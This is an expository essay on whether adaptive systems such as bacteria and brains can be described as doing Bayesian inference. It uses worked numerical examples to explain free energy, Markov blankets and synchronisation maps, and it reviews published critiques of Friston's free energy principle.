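# As-if Bayesian inference in adaptive systems: what the claim means and what would justify it

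## What does it mean to say that a system behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. Statisticians and engineers use it to reason, but neuroscientists and biologists also use it to describe things that never learned statistics, such as a cell that responds to the sugar around it or a brain that works out the shape of a cup from the light on the retina. These systems are adaptive, meaning that they keep some of their own states, or their relation to their surroundings, within limits while conditions change. Most of what matters to them lies outside them, and they have only indirect and noisy contact with it.

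The as-if claim is that one can describe the states or behaviour of an adaptive system as Bayesian inference about something outside it. Its defenders disagree considerably about how much the words "as if" concede. A bacterium with one receptor is enough to illustrate the concepts involved and most of the problems.

### One receptor

Suppose food is near the bacterium one time in five. The prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis "food is near" before any observation, is then 0.2. The cell detects food only through a receptor, which fires with probability 0.8 if food is near and, because receptors are noisy, with probability 0.3 if it is not. These two numbers are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation (the receptor firing) under each hypothesis.

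The prior and likelihoods together make up a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. In this example, the joint probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 that food is near and the receptor fires, 0.04 that food is near and the receptor is silent, 0.24 that food is absent and the receptor fires, and 0.56 that food is absent and the receptor is silent.

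Now the receptor fires. Only the two entries with a firing are still possible, and they add up to 0.40. Food accounts for 0.16 of that, so the probability that food is near is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4. This is the posterior, and the division that produced it is Bayes' rule. The firing has doubled the probability of food, though food is still more likely to be absent than present. If the receptor had stayed silent, the posterior would have been 0.04 / 0.60, or about 0.07.

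Real cells face a messier version of the same problem. According to the review *Systems Biology*, a cell has to act on how many of its receptors are occupied, not on the actual concentration outside, and because binding is random, the most anyone can infer is the probability of each concentration given the occupancy.

Food also comes and goes. When the hidden state itself changes over time, the method is Bayesian filtering, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as two steps repeated: first push the old belief through a model of how the world changes, then correct the result by Bayes' rule when the next observation arrives. Say that food near the cell is still there at the next reading with probability 0.6, and that food turns up with probability 0.1 where there was none. The belief of 0.4 then becomes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 before any new signal,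 and a second firing lifts it to 0.53. If the food could not move, two firings would have lifted the belief to 0.64. Old evidence goes stale in a changing world, and a cell that got no more readings would be back near 0.2 before long. ("Belief", here and throughout this literature, means a probability and implies nothing about conscious opinion.)

### Free energy

Applying Bayes' rule requires dividing by the total probability of the observation, which is 0.40 in the example. This total is a sum over the possible states of the world, so it is easy to compute when there are only two. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls it "obviously intractable" for a brain, whose world has astronomically many possible states. Using variational free energy avoids the division.

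Take any belief *q* that food is near, whether or not it is a good one. Its free energy is the sum of two quantities. One is the divergence of the belief from the posterior (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The other is the surprise of the observation, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the generative model gives it. Surprise in this sense has nothing to do with astonishment; it is large for improbable observations and small for probable ones. For a firing it is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, whatever the belief. If the belief stays at the prior of 0.2 after the firing, the divergence is

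0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) ≈ 0.09,

and the free energy comes to about 1.01. At the posterior it is 0.92, and it rises again beyond that.

| Belief that food is near, after a firing | Divergence from the posterior | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.47 |

So free energy is never smaller than surprise, and equals it only when the belief is the exact posterior. Free energy is useful because one can calculate it without knowing the posterior. The same sum can be rearranged as *q* ln(*q* / 0.16) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / 0.24), where 0.16 and 0.24 come directly from the generative model. Any process that keeps adjusting *q* in small steps that lower this value will settle at 0.4 without dividing by 0.40. This is a large part of the appeal for biology, since chemical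 and neural processes plausibly settle into minima.

If the process can reach only some beliefs, it settles on the best of them. A cell whose chemistry allowed only beliefs of 0.2 and 0.6 would do better with 0.6. This is approximate Bayesian inference, and most claims that brains are Bayesian are about this kind.

A system can also lower free energy by acting to get a less surprising observation. In the toy model, silence has a surprise of 0.51 and a firing has 0.92, so a bacterium that acted to avoid surprise would swim away from food. Those who apply free energy to action therefore use a different prior. In Kenny's account, an organism acts to fulfil predictions, and the predictions must match the sensations that are typical of it in its steady state. For a well-fed bacterium, those include many firing receptors. The prior is then both a forecast of what the organism will sense and a goal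 for its actions.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that perception is a kind of inference is usually credited to the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives priority to Ibn al-Haytham, more than 800 years earlier. In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), Helmholtz described "unconscious inferences" in which past experience supplies a general rule and a new sense impression supplies the case to which the rule applies. This is closer to a syllogism than to Bayesian inference, since it involves no probabilities. Even then, people disagreed about whether the process should be called inference. Helmholtz's rival Ewald Hering accepted the experimental results on how two retinal images become one, but held that the adjustment was inborn and automatic, like a heartbeat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von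 Helmholtz* recounts. Later, in the twentieth century, Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators in machine learning recast approximate Bayesian inference as minimising a quantity with the same mathematical form as the free energy that Helmholtz had introduced into thermodynamics. By 2004, a growing number of psychology experiments had found human perception to be close to the Bayesian optimum. From these results, *The Bayesian brain* (Knill and Pouget, 2004) drew the "Bayesian coding hypothesis", that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions, but added that neurophysiological data on the hypothesis were "almost non-existent".

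The free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies to much more than brains. Friston had earlier argued that living things must minimise free energy because otherwise they would fall apart. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he found this a little circular and reversed the argument. He argued instead that any system that exists and settles into a stable pattern of states behind a statistical boundary (a Markov blanket) will *appear* to minimise free energy, and so appear to infer what lies outside. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues compare this result to the principle of least action in physics, a general description that, by itself, no experiment could refute. They think a falsifiable theory begins when someone commits to a specific generative model for a specific system. The Bayesian coding hypothesis,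 by contrast, is a conjecture about neurons that could turn out to be false, and evidence for either the principle or the hypothesis is not automatically evidence for the other.

The study of as-if agency starts from the observer. It is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) seek a mathematical account of what taking that stance commits one to, and they stay neutral on whether a "true" agent needs anything more. Authors disagree about whether thermostats are agents, but McGregor, timorl and Virgo argue that either way it is worth having a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves as though it were one. Bayesian inference is only part of that project because, as Biehl and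 Virgo (2022) point out in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, a Bayesian reasoner has beliefs but no goals, so it is not yet an agent.

### How strong is the claim?

The wording in this literature often leaves unclear how much an author is claiming. Friston describes systems that "will appear to" infer, and *Bayesian Decision-Making Shapes Phenotypic Landscapes from Differentiation to Cancer* (2026) describes cells that "can be regarded as" decision-makers. Knill and Pouget hypothesize that the brain actually represents probabilities, not just that it behaves as if it did. There are at least three separate claims here, and the bacterium can satisfy one without satisfying the next.

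The weakest claim is that the system's outputs match those of a Bayesian reasoner. To test this, we need to give the bacterium a decision to make. Suppose an enzyme that digests the food takes 1 unit of energy to make, and brings in 4 units if food is near and nothing otherwise. Making it gains energy on average whenever the probability of food is above 0.25. An ideal Bayesian cell would therefore make the enzyme after a firing, when the posterior is 0.4, but not after a silence. A cell that acted on the best single guess ("no food") would wrongly fail to make it after a firing. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, likewise use Bayesian decision theory to explain why a brain would represent uncertainty at all.

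Suppose that a real bacterium does exactly this. A bare wire from the receptor to the enzyme's gene would do it too. The earlier example with moving food doesn't distinguish the wire from an ideal filter either. In that example, the filter's belief is always at least 0.26 after the receptor fires and at most 0.18 after it stays silent, so the filter and the wire make the same choice after every possible history.

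This version of the claim therefore raises the question of which other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, and the less obvious question of how much of the match depends on the prior and payoffs the observer chose. If the enzyme brought in only 2 units, the threshold would be 0.5 and the same cell would look wasteful. But if the observer then raised the cell's assumed prior from 0.2 to 0.3, a firing would give a posterior of 0.53, and the cell would look rational again.

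Theory gives some reason to expect cells to behave as if they were doing Bayesian inference. *Environmental Statistics and Optimal Regulation* (2014) presents a calculation in which combining a prior with a measurement is advantageous when the sensor is moderately noisy, so that its readings are informative but prior knowledge still helps. In the simulations of *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments* (2016), microbes that inferred hidden features of their surroundings could outgrow those that did not. These results concern whether inference would be advantageous, and experiments are needed to determine whether cells evolved to behave this way and by what mechanism.

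A stronger claim is that an observer can map the system's internal states to beliefs so that, whenever the states change, the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. The wire does not satisfy this claim, even though its outputs match the ideal filter's perfectly. It is in the same state after one firing as after two, while the filter moves from 0.4 to 0.53, and one state cannot be mapped to both numbers.

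The wire fails under one generative model but would pass under another. If chance decided afresh before each reading whether food was near, earlier readings would be irrelevant and the right belief after any firing would be 0.4, so the wire would pass. The result therefore depends on which model the observer uses. According to Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, that model does not have to be true of the world. A system's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about its surroundings, and its dynamics alone cannot single out one correct interpretation. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) states more bluntly that the model "belongs as much to the observer as it does to the system itself".

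Both of these claims fit an instrumental reading, on which Bayesian language is a useful description of the system without implying anything about what happens inside it. The strongest claim is the literal reading, on which the system itself has states that represent probabilities and processes that update and use them.

Suppose the bacterium has a protein whose level rises by 0.98 units at each firing and falls by 1.25 at each silence. If the food stays put, the level matches the logarithm of the odds on food exactly, up to a constant, and anyone who knows the conversion can calculate the posterior from it. But if nothing else in the cell responds to that protein, it is hard to see in what sense the *cell* has the belief. *Probabilistic Inference with Polymerizing Biochemical Circuits* (2022) makes this distinction for real biochemistry, requiring that a cell's states not only contain the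 information but hold it in a form that other molecular processes can use. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about how much use, and of what kind, would make a correlated protein a representation of a probability.

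## How does the free energy principle get from a boundary to inference?

The protein in the bacterium tracked the odds on food because its level rose and fell by exactly the right amounts. The free energy principle requires much less. According to *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a boundary and a stable pattern of states are enough for "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". The clearest argument for this is in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021). It uses little more than the algebra of normal distributions, and we can follow it with an example world described by three numbers.

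### The boundary and the steady state

The argument begins by dividing the states of the world into external states, internal states, and the blanket states between them. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) gives an example from vision, in which the position of an object is an external state, the light falling on the retina is a blanket state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state. For a bacterium, Da Costa and colleagues place the cell membrane in the blanket, along with the actin filaments, protein fibres that give the cell its shape and let it move.

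The middle group is a Markov blanket if internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket state. In that case, the cortex still carries information about the object, but someone who knew the exact pattern on the retina would learn nothing more about the object by also looking at the cortex.

Not everything has such a boundary. Friston argued in 2013 that a cell's surface can form a Markov blanket but that a candle flame has none, because the flow of gas destroys any arrangement of the flame's molecules almost at once.

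The other ingredient is a steady state, in which the probability distribution over states does not change with time. The system can keep moving, but how often it visits each state stays fixed. Organisms must constantly take in energy to hold their steady states, so *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) and most of the literature use the term "non-equilibrium" steady state.

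### Two earlier versions

Friston's 2013 argument starts from a system in a steady state, which drifts, on average, towards its most probable states while noise keeps knocking it away. The drift is like climbing a hill by a winding path, where height stands for probability. Friston noticed that internal states seem to climb this hill even though its shape depends on external states that do not push them directly. They behave as if they knew where they were among these hidden states. He then supposed that internal states encode a probability distribution over external states, and argued that the climb forces this distribution to match the posterior. He called this a "heuristic proof". Martin Biehl and colleagues criticised the derivation in 2021. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2023), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues allow that the criticism may undermine it, but they think that newer proofs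 stand.

Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, reversed the order of the argument. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a posterior over external states. Friston defined that internal state's belief as this posterior, so their match is true by definition and needs no proof. He acknowledged that the resulting version of free energy could be read as a mathematical "sleight of hand".

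The assignment still fails if two blanket states share a most likely internal state but have different posteriors, because that internal state would have to be assigned two beliefs. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, wrote down the required function from internal to external states and noted that it exists if different blanket states always give different most likely internal states. This condition is stricter than necessary, and the 2021 paper gives the exact one for Gaussian steady states.

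### A zero in the precision matrix

The precision matrix of a Gaussian distribution is the inverse of its covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables varies together. A zero in the precision matrix means that the corresponding two variables are independent given all the others. A Gaussian steady state therefore has a Markov blanket exactly when every entry that pairs an internal variable with an external one is zero.

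Da Costa and colleagues give an example with one external state *e*, one blanket state *b* and one internal state *i*, all measured from their averages. This is its precision matrix:

| | *e* | *b* | *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *i* | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The probability of any combination of the three is therefore proportional to

exp(−(*e*² + *eb*) − (*i*² + *ib*) − *b*²).

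No term multiplies *e* by *i*, so for a fixed *b* the expression splits into a factor that contains only *e* and a factor that contains only *i*. This means *e* and *i* are independent given *b*. Completing the square turns *e*² + *eb* into (*e* + *b*/2)² − *b*²/4, so for a given *b* the external state has a normal distribution with mean −*b*/2 and variance 1/2. The internal state has a term of the same form, and therefore the same mean and variance.

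When *b* is unknown, the inside and outside are correlated. Inverting the matrix gives a variance of 1 for *b* and 0.75 for each of the others, with a correlation of 1/3 between *e* and *i*.

### The synchronisation map

The synchronisation map takes the average internal state for a given blanket state to the average external state for that same blanket state. In the example both averages are −*b*/2, so the map is the identity, taking 0.3 to 0.3. If the internal state responded half as strongly to the blanket, with an average of −*b*/4, the map would double its input.

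Da Costa and colleagues prove (Lemma 2.3) that such a map exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. Suppose a blanket has two components and the average internal state depends only on their sum. The map exists if the average external state also depends only on the sum, but not if it depends on the difference. With one internal, one external and one blanket variable, the map fails to exist only if the blanket variable is related to the external variable but not to the internal one.

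This requirement is mild in one common case. If the inside has at least as many dimensions as the blanket, and the coefficients linking them are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the map exists with probability 1. A brain that compresses the signals from its receptors has no such guarantee. When the map does not exist, Da Costa and colleagues call the resulting representation "partly degenerate". In their one-dimensional example, the predictions read off the inside are zero whatever the state of the blanket.

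One proposal for non-Gaussian steady states is to approximate the distribution by a Gaussian around one of its peaks, which makes the inference approximate too.

### From the map to free energy

Each blanket state has an average internal state, which maps to an average external state. To get to Bayesian inference, Da Costa and colleagues assign a probability distribution to each internal state. The distribution's mean is the external state that the internal state maps to, and its variance is that of the true posterior. In the example, the distribution for internal state *i* is normal with mean *i* and variance 1/2. When the internal state equals its average, −*b*/2, this distribution is the posterior.

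In this Gaussian setting, the variance of the belief is the same for every internal state, so the belief never becomes more or less certain. The internal state determines only the mean, and the observer gets the variance from the steady-state distribution.

Free energy now enters in a slightly different form from that in the bacterium example. It is still a divergence plus a surprise, but the surprise is that of the blanket state and the internal state together, so it too depends on the internal state. For the example, the formulas of Da Costa and colleagues give

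free energy = (*i* + *b*/2)² + [(*i* + *b*/2)² + *b*²/2 + 1.49],

where the first term is the divergence and the bracket is the surprise. If the blanket state is 1, the average internal state is −0.5, and a few other internal states compare with it as follows:

| Internal state | Divergence from the posterior | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 3.99 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
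| 0 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 3.99 |

The theorem's conclusion is that the average internal state minimises free energy. The surprise is lowest at −0.5 because the mean of a normal distribution is also its most probable value, which has nothing to do with the outside. The divergence is zero at −0.5 because the observer used the synchronisation map to build the belief. The minimisation therefore follows once the map exists, and a system could fail to satisfy the theorem only by lacking the map.

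### The average state and the actual one

The theorem concerns the *average* internal state for a given blanket state. The actual internal state fluctuates around that average. Da Costa and colleagues do not quantify how good the beliefs read off the actual state are in their example, but this is easy to calculate.

The divergence is (*i* + *b*/2)², the squared distance of the internal state from its own average. Its mean is simply the variance of the internal state for a given *b*, which is 1/2. So the belief lies on average 0.5 nats from the posterior. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and the divergences in the tables are in nats too.)

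For comparison, take a belief that never changes at all. The obvious choice is the overall distribution of the external state, with mean 0 and variance 0.75. For a normal belief with mean *m* and variance *v*, the divergence from a posterior with mean −*b*/2 and variance 1/2 is

½ ln(0.5/*v*) + *v* + (*m* + *b*/2)² − ½.

With *m* = 0 and *v* = 0.75 this comes to −0.203 + 0.75 + *b*²/4 − 0.5. The average of *b*² is 1, so the average divergence is about 0.30 nats. An observer who ignored the system and always held this fixed belief would therefore do better, on average, than one who used the synchronisation map to read a belief off the inside.

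This happens because the internal state is mostly noise. Only 0.25 of its total variance of 0.75 comes from the blanket. The other 0.5 is fluctuation, which the map treats as signal. The internal state still carries information about *e*. The best prediction of *e* from *i* alone has mean *i*/3 and variance 2/3, and by the same formula it lies on average about 0.19 nats from the posterior. But this is a different way of interpreting the internal state from the one in the theorem.

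| Belief about the external state | Average divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|
| Mean *i*, variance 1/2 (synchronisation map) | 0.50 |
| Mean 0, variance 3/4 (fixed) | 0.30 |
| Mean *i*/3, variance 2/3 (best prediction from *i*) | 0.19 |

Averaging internal states would reduce the divergence. Da Costa and colleagues compare their average internal state to the averages that neurophysiologists take over many responses to the same stimulus. If an experimenter records *n* independent internal states at the same blanket state and applies the map to their mean, the average divergence falls to 0.5/*n*, so two recordings are enough to do better than the fixed belief. The system itself can't average this way because it has only its current internal state.

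The figure of 0.5 is specific to this matrix. Other Gaussian steady states have the same map and the same posteriors but different internal variances. The divergence would average 0.05 nats with an internal variance of 0.05, and 5 nats with a variance of 5. The theorem holds in all of these cases, so distinguishing a system that tracks its surroundings well from one that hardly tracks them at all requires measuring the fluctuations.

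### How the states move

A steady state does not determine how the system moves, since many different dynamics share the same distribution. In the simplest dynamics for the example, with independent noise of unit strength on each variable, the average rates of change are:

- external: −(*e* + *b*/2)
- blanket: −(*b* + *e*/2 + *i*/2)
- internal: −(*i* + *b*/2)

The internal state always drifts towards −*b*/2, the posterior mean. This looks a lot like a system correcting its beliefs when it gets new evidence.

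Da Costa and colleagues also simulate a system's response to a surprising event by starting it at an improbable blanket state. Its free energy, averaged over many runs, falls almost steadily as the system relaxes. They call this overall decrease the essence of the free energy principle and say it happens because the probable regions of the steady state have low free energy. The decrease need not be steady, because the solenoidal flow, the part of the motion that circulates along contours of equal probability, can raise free energy for a while.

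In the three-variable example, none of this fall in free energy comes from better beliefs. Suppose *b* starts at 4, four standard deviations from its mean, and the other two states are drawn from their distributions given that value. Average free energy then falls from about 10.5 to about 3.0, and the whole fall of 7.5 comes from the term *b*²/2 as the blanket returns to normal. The average divergence between belief and posterior starts and ends at 0.5 nats, rising to about 0.66 in between because the internal state lags behind the blanket.

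### A blanket can leak

It is natural to think of a Markov blanket as a wall that influences have to pass through. However, the blanket in the theorem is a property of the steady-state distribution, and Da Costa and colleagues show (in their Remark 3.2) that it does not rule out direct influence between inside and outside. They keep the precision matrix and add a solenoidal flow that links *e* and *i*. The average rates of change become:

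- external: −(*e* + 1.5*b* + 2*i*)
- blanket: −(*b* + *e*/2 + *i*/2)
- internal: −(*i* − 0.5*b* − 2*e*)

The external state now directly affects the internal state, with a coefficient four times that of the blanket. But the steady state, the zero in the precision matrix, the map and the beliefs are all unchanged.

For a given *b* and *i*, the external state averages −*b*/2, so the direct push 2*e* averages −*b*. Adding this to the other terms gives an average drift of −(*i* + *b*/2), as before. The direct influence disappears only on average, and at any particular moment the outside is still acting on the inside without going through the blanket.

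Two states that do not influence each other directly can still be dependent given the blanket, so pointing to a cell membrane is not enough to establish the blanket that the theorem needs. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, has since come to think that the proper boundary is a blanket over whole trajectories instead of momentary states. Researchers also disagree about whether blankets are real boundaries or a modeller's device.

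### Whose generative model?

Inference requires a generative model, and in this theorem that model is the steady-state distribution. The model treats external states as causes of the blanket and internal states. In the example, the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.75, because that is the external state's distribution at steady state.

The observer of the bacterium could choose the prior, and Virgo and colleagues allowed the model to be false. Under the free energy principle, the model follows from the statistics of the world once one has decided which states are internal and which are in the blanket, so it must be accurate. But it is hard to see in what sense the model belongs to the system. It is a distribution over all the states, including the external ones, and an observer who saw only the internal states could not calculate the map or the width of the beliefs,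 because doing so requires knowing that distribution.

The result is also symmetrical. Swapping *e* and *i* in the example leaves the matrix unchanged, so if the inside infers the outside, the outside infers the inside just as accurately. Ramstead and colleagues accept this in general terms and describe internal and external states as tracking each other. Parr and colleagues make a related point about scale. The members of a population appear to infer what lies outside it, but if we draw the blanket around a single member, the others become states that this member infers. I suppose a defender would say we should expect this from such a general description. But the symmetry means that the theorem gives no reason to call one side the agent and the other its environment.

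The posterior in the theorem also depends only on the *present* blanket state, whereas Bayesian filtering uses the whole history of observations. In the simplest dynamics above, the blanket's past movements hold some extra information about the external state, because *e* affects how *b* changes. An ideal filter using the full history of *b* and *i* would estimate *e* with a variance of 2(√5 − 2), or about 0.47, instead of 0.5.

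The gain is small here, but filtering also conflicts in principle with the Markov blanket condition. An internal state that stored the filter's belief would carry information about the outside beyond what the present blanket state provides, which the condition forbids. In the example of the bacterium with moving food, with the receptor as the blanket, an ideal filter's belief also depends on earlier firings, so its internal state is informative even to someone who knows that the receptor has just fired. The bare wire satisfies the condition because it keeps only the last reading.

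As a remedy, Da Costa and colleagues suggest letting the states include rates of change, such as velocity, so that internal states infer something about trajectories. They note that this would be consistent with Bayesian filtering, but leave it as an extension.

### Active states

The account so far covers only perception. To include action, Da Costa and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, such as receptors, and active states, such as muscles. For a bacterium, they treat the membrane as sensory and the actin filaments as active.

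The same mathematical step applies to active states. Each sensory state has an average active state, and the average active and internal states together minimise free energy. Suppose the sensory state has a variance of 1 and its covariance with the active state is −0.5. The average active state is then minus half the sensory state. If the sensory state is temperature, measured from its usual value, a rise of 2 degrees goes with an action of −1 on average, which looks like a thermostat turning down the heating.

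Da Costa and colleagues use this to draw a comparison with control engineering. They show that the average active and internal states also minimise a weighted sum of squares that measures how far the system is from zero, which they interpret as its target. In one simulation, the active state rises after a disturbance and the sensory state plunges, with a short delay that resembles a reaction time. Under further assumptions about the sensory signal, the average active state resembles a PID controller, the standard industrial device that corrects an error using its present size, accumulated total and rate of change.

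The target, however, is just the average of the steady state, so a system that is usually in poor condition would appear to be steering towards poor condition. The result also does not show that the actions steer the system. A needle that swings left whenever the temperature rises, but has no effect on the temperature, can have the same covariance with temperature as the thermostat. If it does, its average position minimises free energy just as well.

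To distinguish the needle from the thermostat, one has to know what influences what. Friston's 2013 version specified this by defining active states as those influenced by internal but not external states, and sensory states the other way round. Ramstead and colleagues use the same definitions and also require active states to affect external ones, which the needle does not do. In the 2021 theorem, "active" and "sensory" are only labels for parts of the blanket, and the minimisation result holds however one divides it.

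## Does that derivation hold, and do real systems meet its conditions?

The needle and the thermostat can have the same steady state and differ only in what influences what. Much of the criticism of the free energy principle starts from this distinction between influences and statistics, because the principle's supporters have defined the Markov blanket sometimes by one and sometimes by the other. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) pointed out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that nobody had established how the two definitions relate.

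### Two kinds of blanket

Friston's 2013 definition of a blanket requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the sensory and active states. The later definition, which the 2021 theorem uses, is statistical, and we have already seen a system that satisfies it even though its outside acts directly on its inside. Biehl and colleagues prove that a system can also satisfy the 2013 definition without satisfying the later one.

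One of their examples has an external state *e*, a sensory state *s*, an active state *a* and an internal state *i*, all subject to independent noise and all decaying towards zero at rate 1. The sensory and active states influence each other and both *e* and *i*. The external state influences only *s*, and the internal state influences only *a*. Each of these influences has a strength of −2/3. Although *e* and *i* don't directly influence each other, they still have a correlation of about 0.15 conditional on *s* and *a*.

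The reason is that earlier blanket states can still affect both sides. If *s* was high a moment ago, it pushed both *e* and *i* down, and both may still be low after *s* has returned to normal. The present blanket state then no longer reflects the push, although *e* and *i* still do.

### Counterexamples to the lemma

The 2013 argument relies on a result Friston called the free energy lemma to get from the blanket to inference. Roughly, the lemma states that one can assign each internal state a belief about the external states so that the internal and active states drift down the free energy of that belief. Biehl and colleagues show that this is false in general, even for systems that have both kinds of blanket.

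In their simplest counterexample, four variables again decay towards zero under noise, and the only influence between them is that the active state *a* pushes the external state with a strength of 1/2. The external state then averages *a*/4 for a given *a*. The internal state is not connected to anything, but suppose we assign it a belief about the external state anyway. Descent on surprise alone already gives the exact drift of *a*, so the lemma can hold only if the other part of free energy, the divergence between the belief and the posterior, stays constant as *a* changes. But the posterior changes with *a* while the belief depends only on the internal state, so the divergence changes too, whatever belief we choose.

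Another example satisfies the lemma even though its belief can be far from the posterior. The four variables form a chain, *e*–*s*–*a*–*i*, in which neighbours are coupled with a strength of 1/2. The posterior for *e* has mean *s*/2 and variance 1. Now give every internal state the same belief, a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. Its divergence from the posterior is ½(10 − *s*/2)², which depends on neither *a* nor *i*, so the internal and active states do drift down the free energy. Yet the belief never changes, and when *s* is 0 its divergence from the posterior is 50 nats. A slope of zero everywhere in *a* and *i* means only that the divergence is constant in those directions, so Friston was wrong to infer in his proof that it must be zero.

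The original derivation also relied on unstated assumptions. It dropped every solenoidal term (the circulating part of the flow) that links one group of states to another. Parr, Da Costa and Friston explicitly assumed in 2019 that most of these terms are zero. Biehl and colleagues show that this assumption, together with the ban on direct influences, turns the system into a chain like the one above, where the sensory states act on the internal states only through the active ones. It is then questionable whether they should be called "sensory".

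### What the reply conceded and repaired

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied six months later in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They granted that the absence of direct influences does not in general produce a statistical blanket. They said the principle applies only to systems that have both, and that early versions had not made this explicit. They also granted that Friston's 2013 paper did not specify which internal states encode beliefs, and acknowledged at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph.

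Their repair restricts the solenoidal flow, which may link internal states with active ones and external states with sensory ones, but not states from different pairs. They also require active states to be independent of external ones, and sensory states of internal ones, given all other states. Systems of this form have both kinds of blanket. The example with the unconnected internal state breaks the condition on the flow because the one-way influence of *a* on *e* creates a solenoidal link between them. In systems of the repaired form, an active state can still directly influence the external state, but only if the external and sensory states circulate around each other.

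Friston, Da Costa and Parr point out that the newer theory assigns beliefs to the *average* internal state for each blanket state, so counterexamples to the lemma that assign them to the actual internal state do not apply to it. Biehl and colleagues had already exempted that theory from their critique, calling it a different proposal. But they questioned why the belief should be credited to the inside, since the average internal state is a function of the blanket state and so carries no more information about the outside than the blanket state does.

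In their reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr treat the size of the divergence as unimportant. If the divergence is about the same for all average internal states, it adds a constant to the free energy and leaves the slopes unchanged, and only the slopes matter for the dynamics. They add that nothing guarantees the divergence is constant, and conclude that one can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". By this standard, a system whose belief always has a mean ten units too high would count as performing inference, which seems to stretch the word quite far. If the beliefs are to be accurate, the accuracy has to come from the synchronisation map, where it holds by definition.

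### How rare are exact blankets?

The repaired conditions could be common or rare. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for them in weakly coupled linear systems, which are about the simplest systems that can sense, act and stay out of equilibrium. They assumed that a system's inside and outside do not influence each other directly, then expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strengths.

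At first order the blanket holds. At second order, for noise of unit strength, the entry that pairs *e* with *i* is

−¼ × [(effect of *s* on *e*) × (effect of *s* on *i*) + (effect of *a* on *e*) × (effect of *a* on *i*)].

This shared influence of past blanket states disappears if the two products cancel, or if no blanket state affects both internal and external states. The second condition holds in a chain and in a one-way loop where *e* affects *s*, *s* affects *i*, *i* affects *a*, and *a* affects *e*. Few other systems have an exact blanket, and stronger coupling generally destroys the exact blanket even in these unless the coupling is perfectly symmetric.

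An exact blanket is a demanding requirement, however. If every coupling is 0.1, the entry is −0.005, compared with 1 on the diagonal, so the inside and outside have a correlation of only about 0.005 given the blanket. Aguilera and colleagues accept that a blanket can be a reasonable approximation when coupling is very weak. The solenoidal condition is a worse approximation because its violations are first order in the coupling strength. If an active state influences the external state with a strength of 0.1 and the external state does not influence it back, this creates a forbidden solenoidal link of 0.05. Removing all such links at first order requires symmetric couplings between groups, with no direct influence of active states on external states or of sensory states on internal states. Aguilera and colleagues think that this rules out most living things, which depend on asymmetric exchanges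 of matter and energy with their surroundings.

The synchronisation map, by contrast, is easy to get in these systems, and it does not need a Markov blanket at all.

### When the average flow misleads

Aguilera and colleagues consider another problem more serious. The free energy argument describes the average drift of a system's states for a given blanket state, and that average need not resemble how the system actually moves.

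In the earlier example with *e*, *b* and *i*, the internal state drifts at −(*i* + *b*/2). For any given *b*, *i* averages −*b*/2, so the average drift is zero. The most likely internal state is also −*b*/2, so it moves whenever *b* does, but someone using the average drift would predict that it stays still. In the simulations of Aguilera and colleagues, a trajectory built from the average drift fails to reproduce the structure of the real one, even with very little noise.

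The average drift can even point the wrong way. Suppose *e* and *b* both decay at rate 1, *b* pushes *e* with strength 1, and *e* pushes *b* with strength −1/2. Without noise, every trajectory spirals in to zero. But for a given *b*, the external state *e* averages 2*b*/11, so the average drift of *e* is *b* − 2*b*/11 = 9*b*/11, which points away from zero. Anyone who took these averages to describe the dynamics would think the system was moving away from zero. Aguilera and colleagues give a similar two-variable example.

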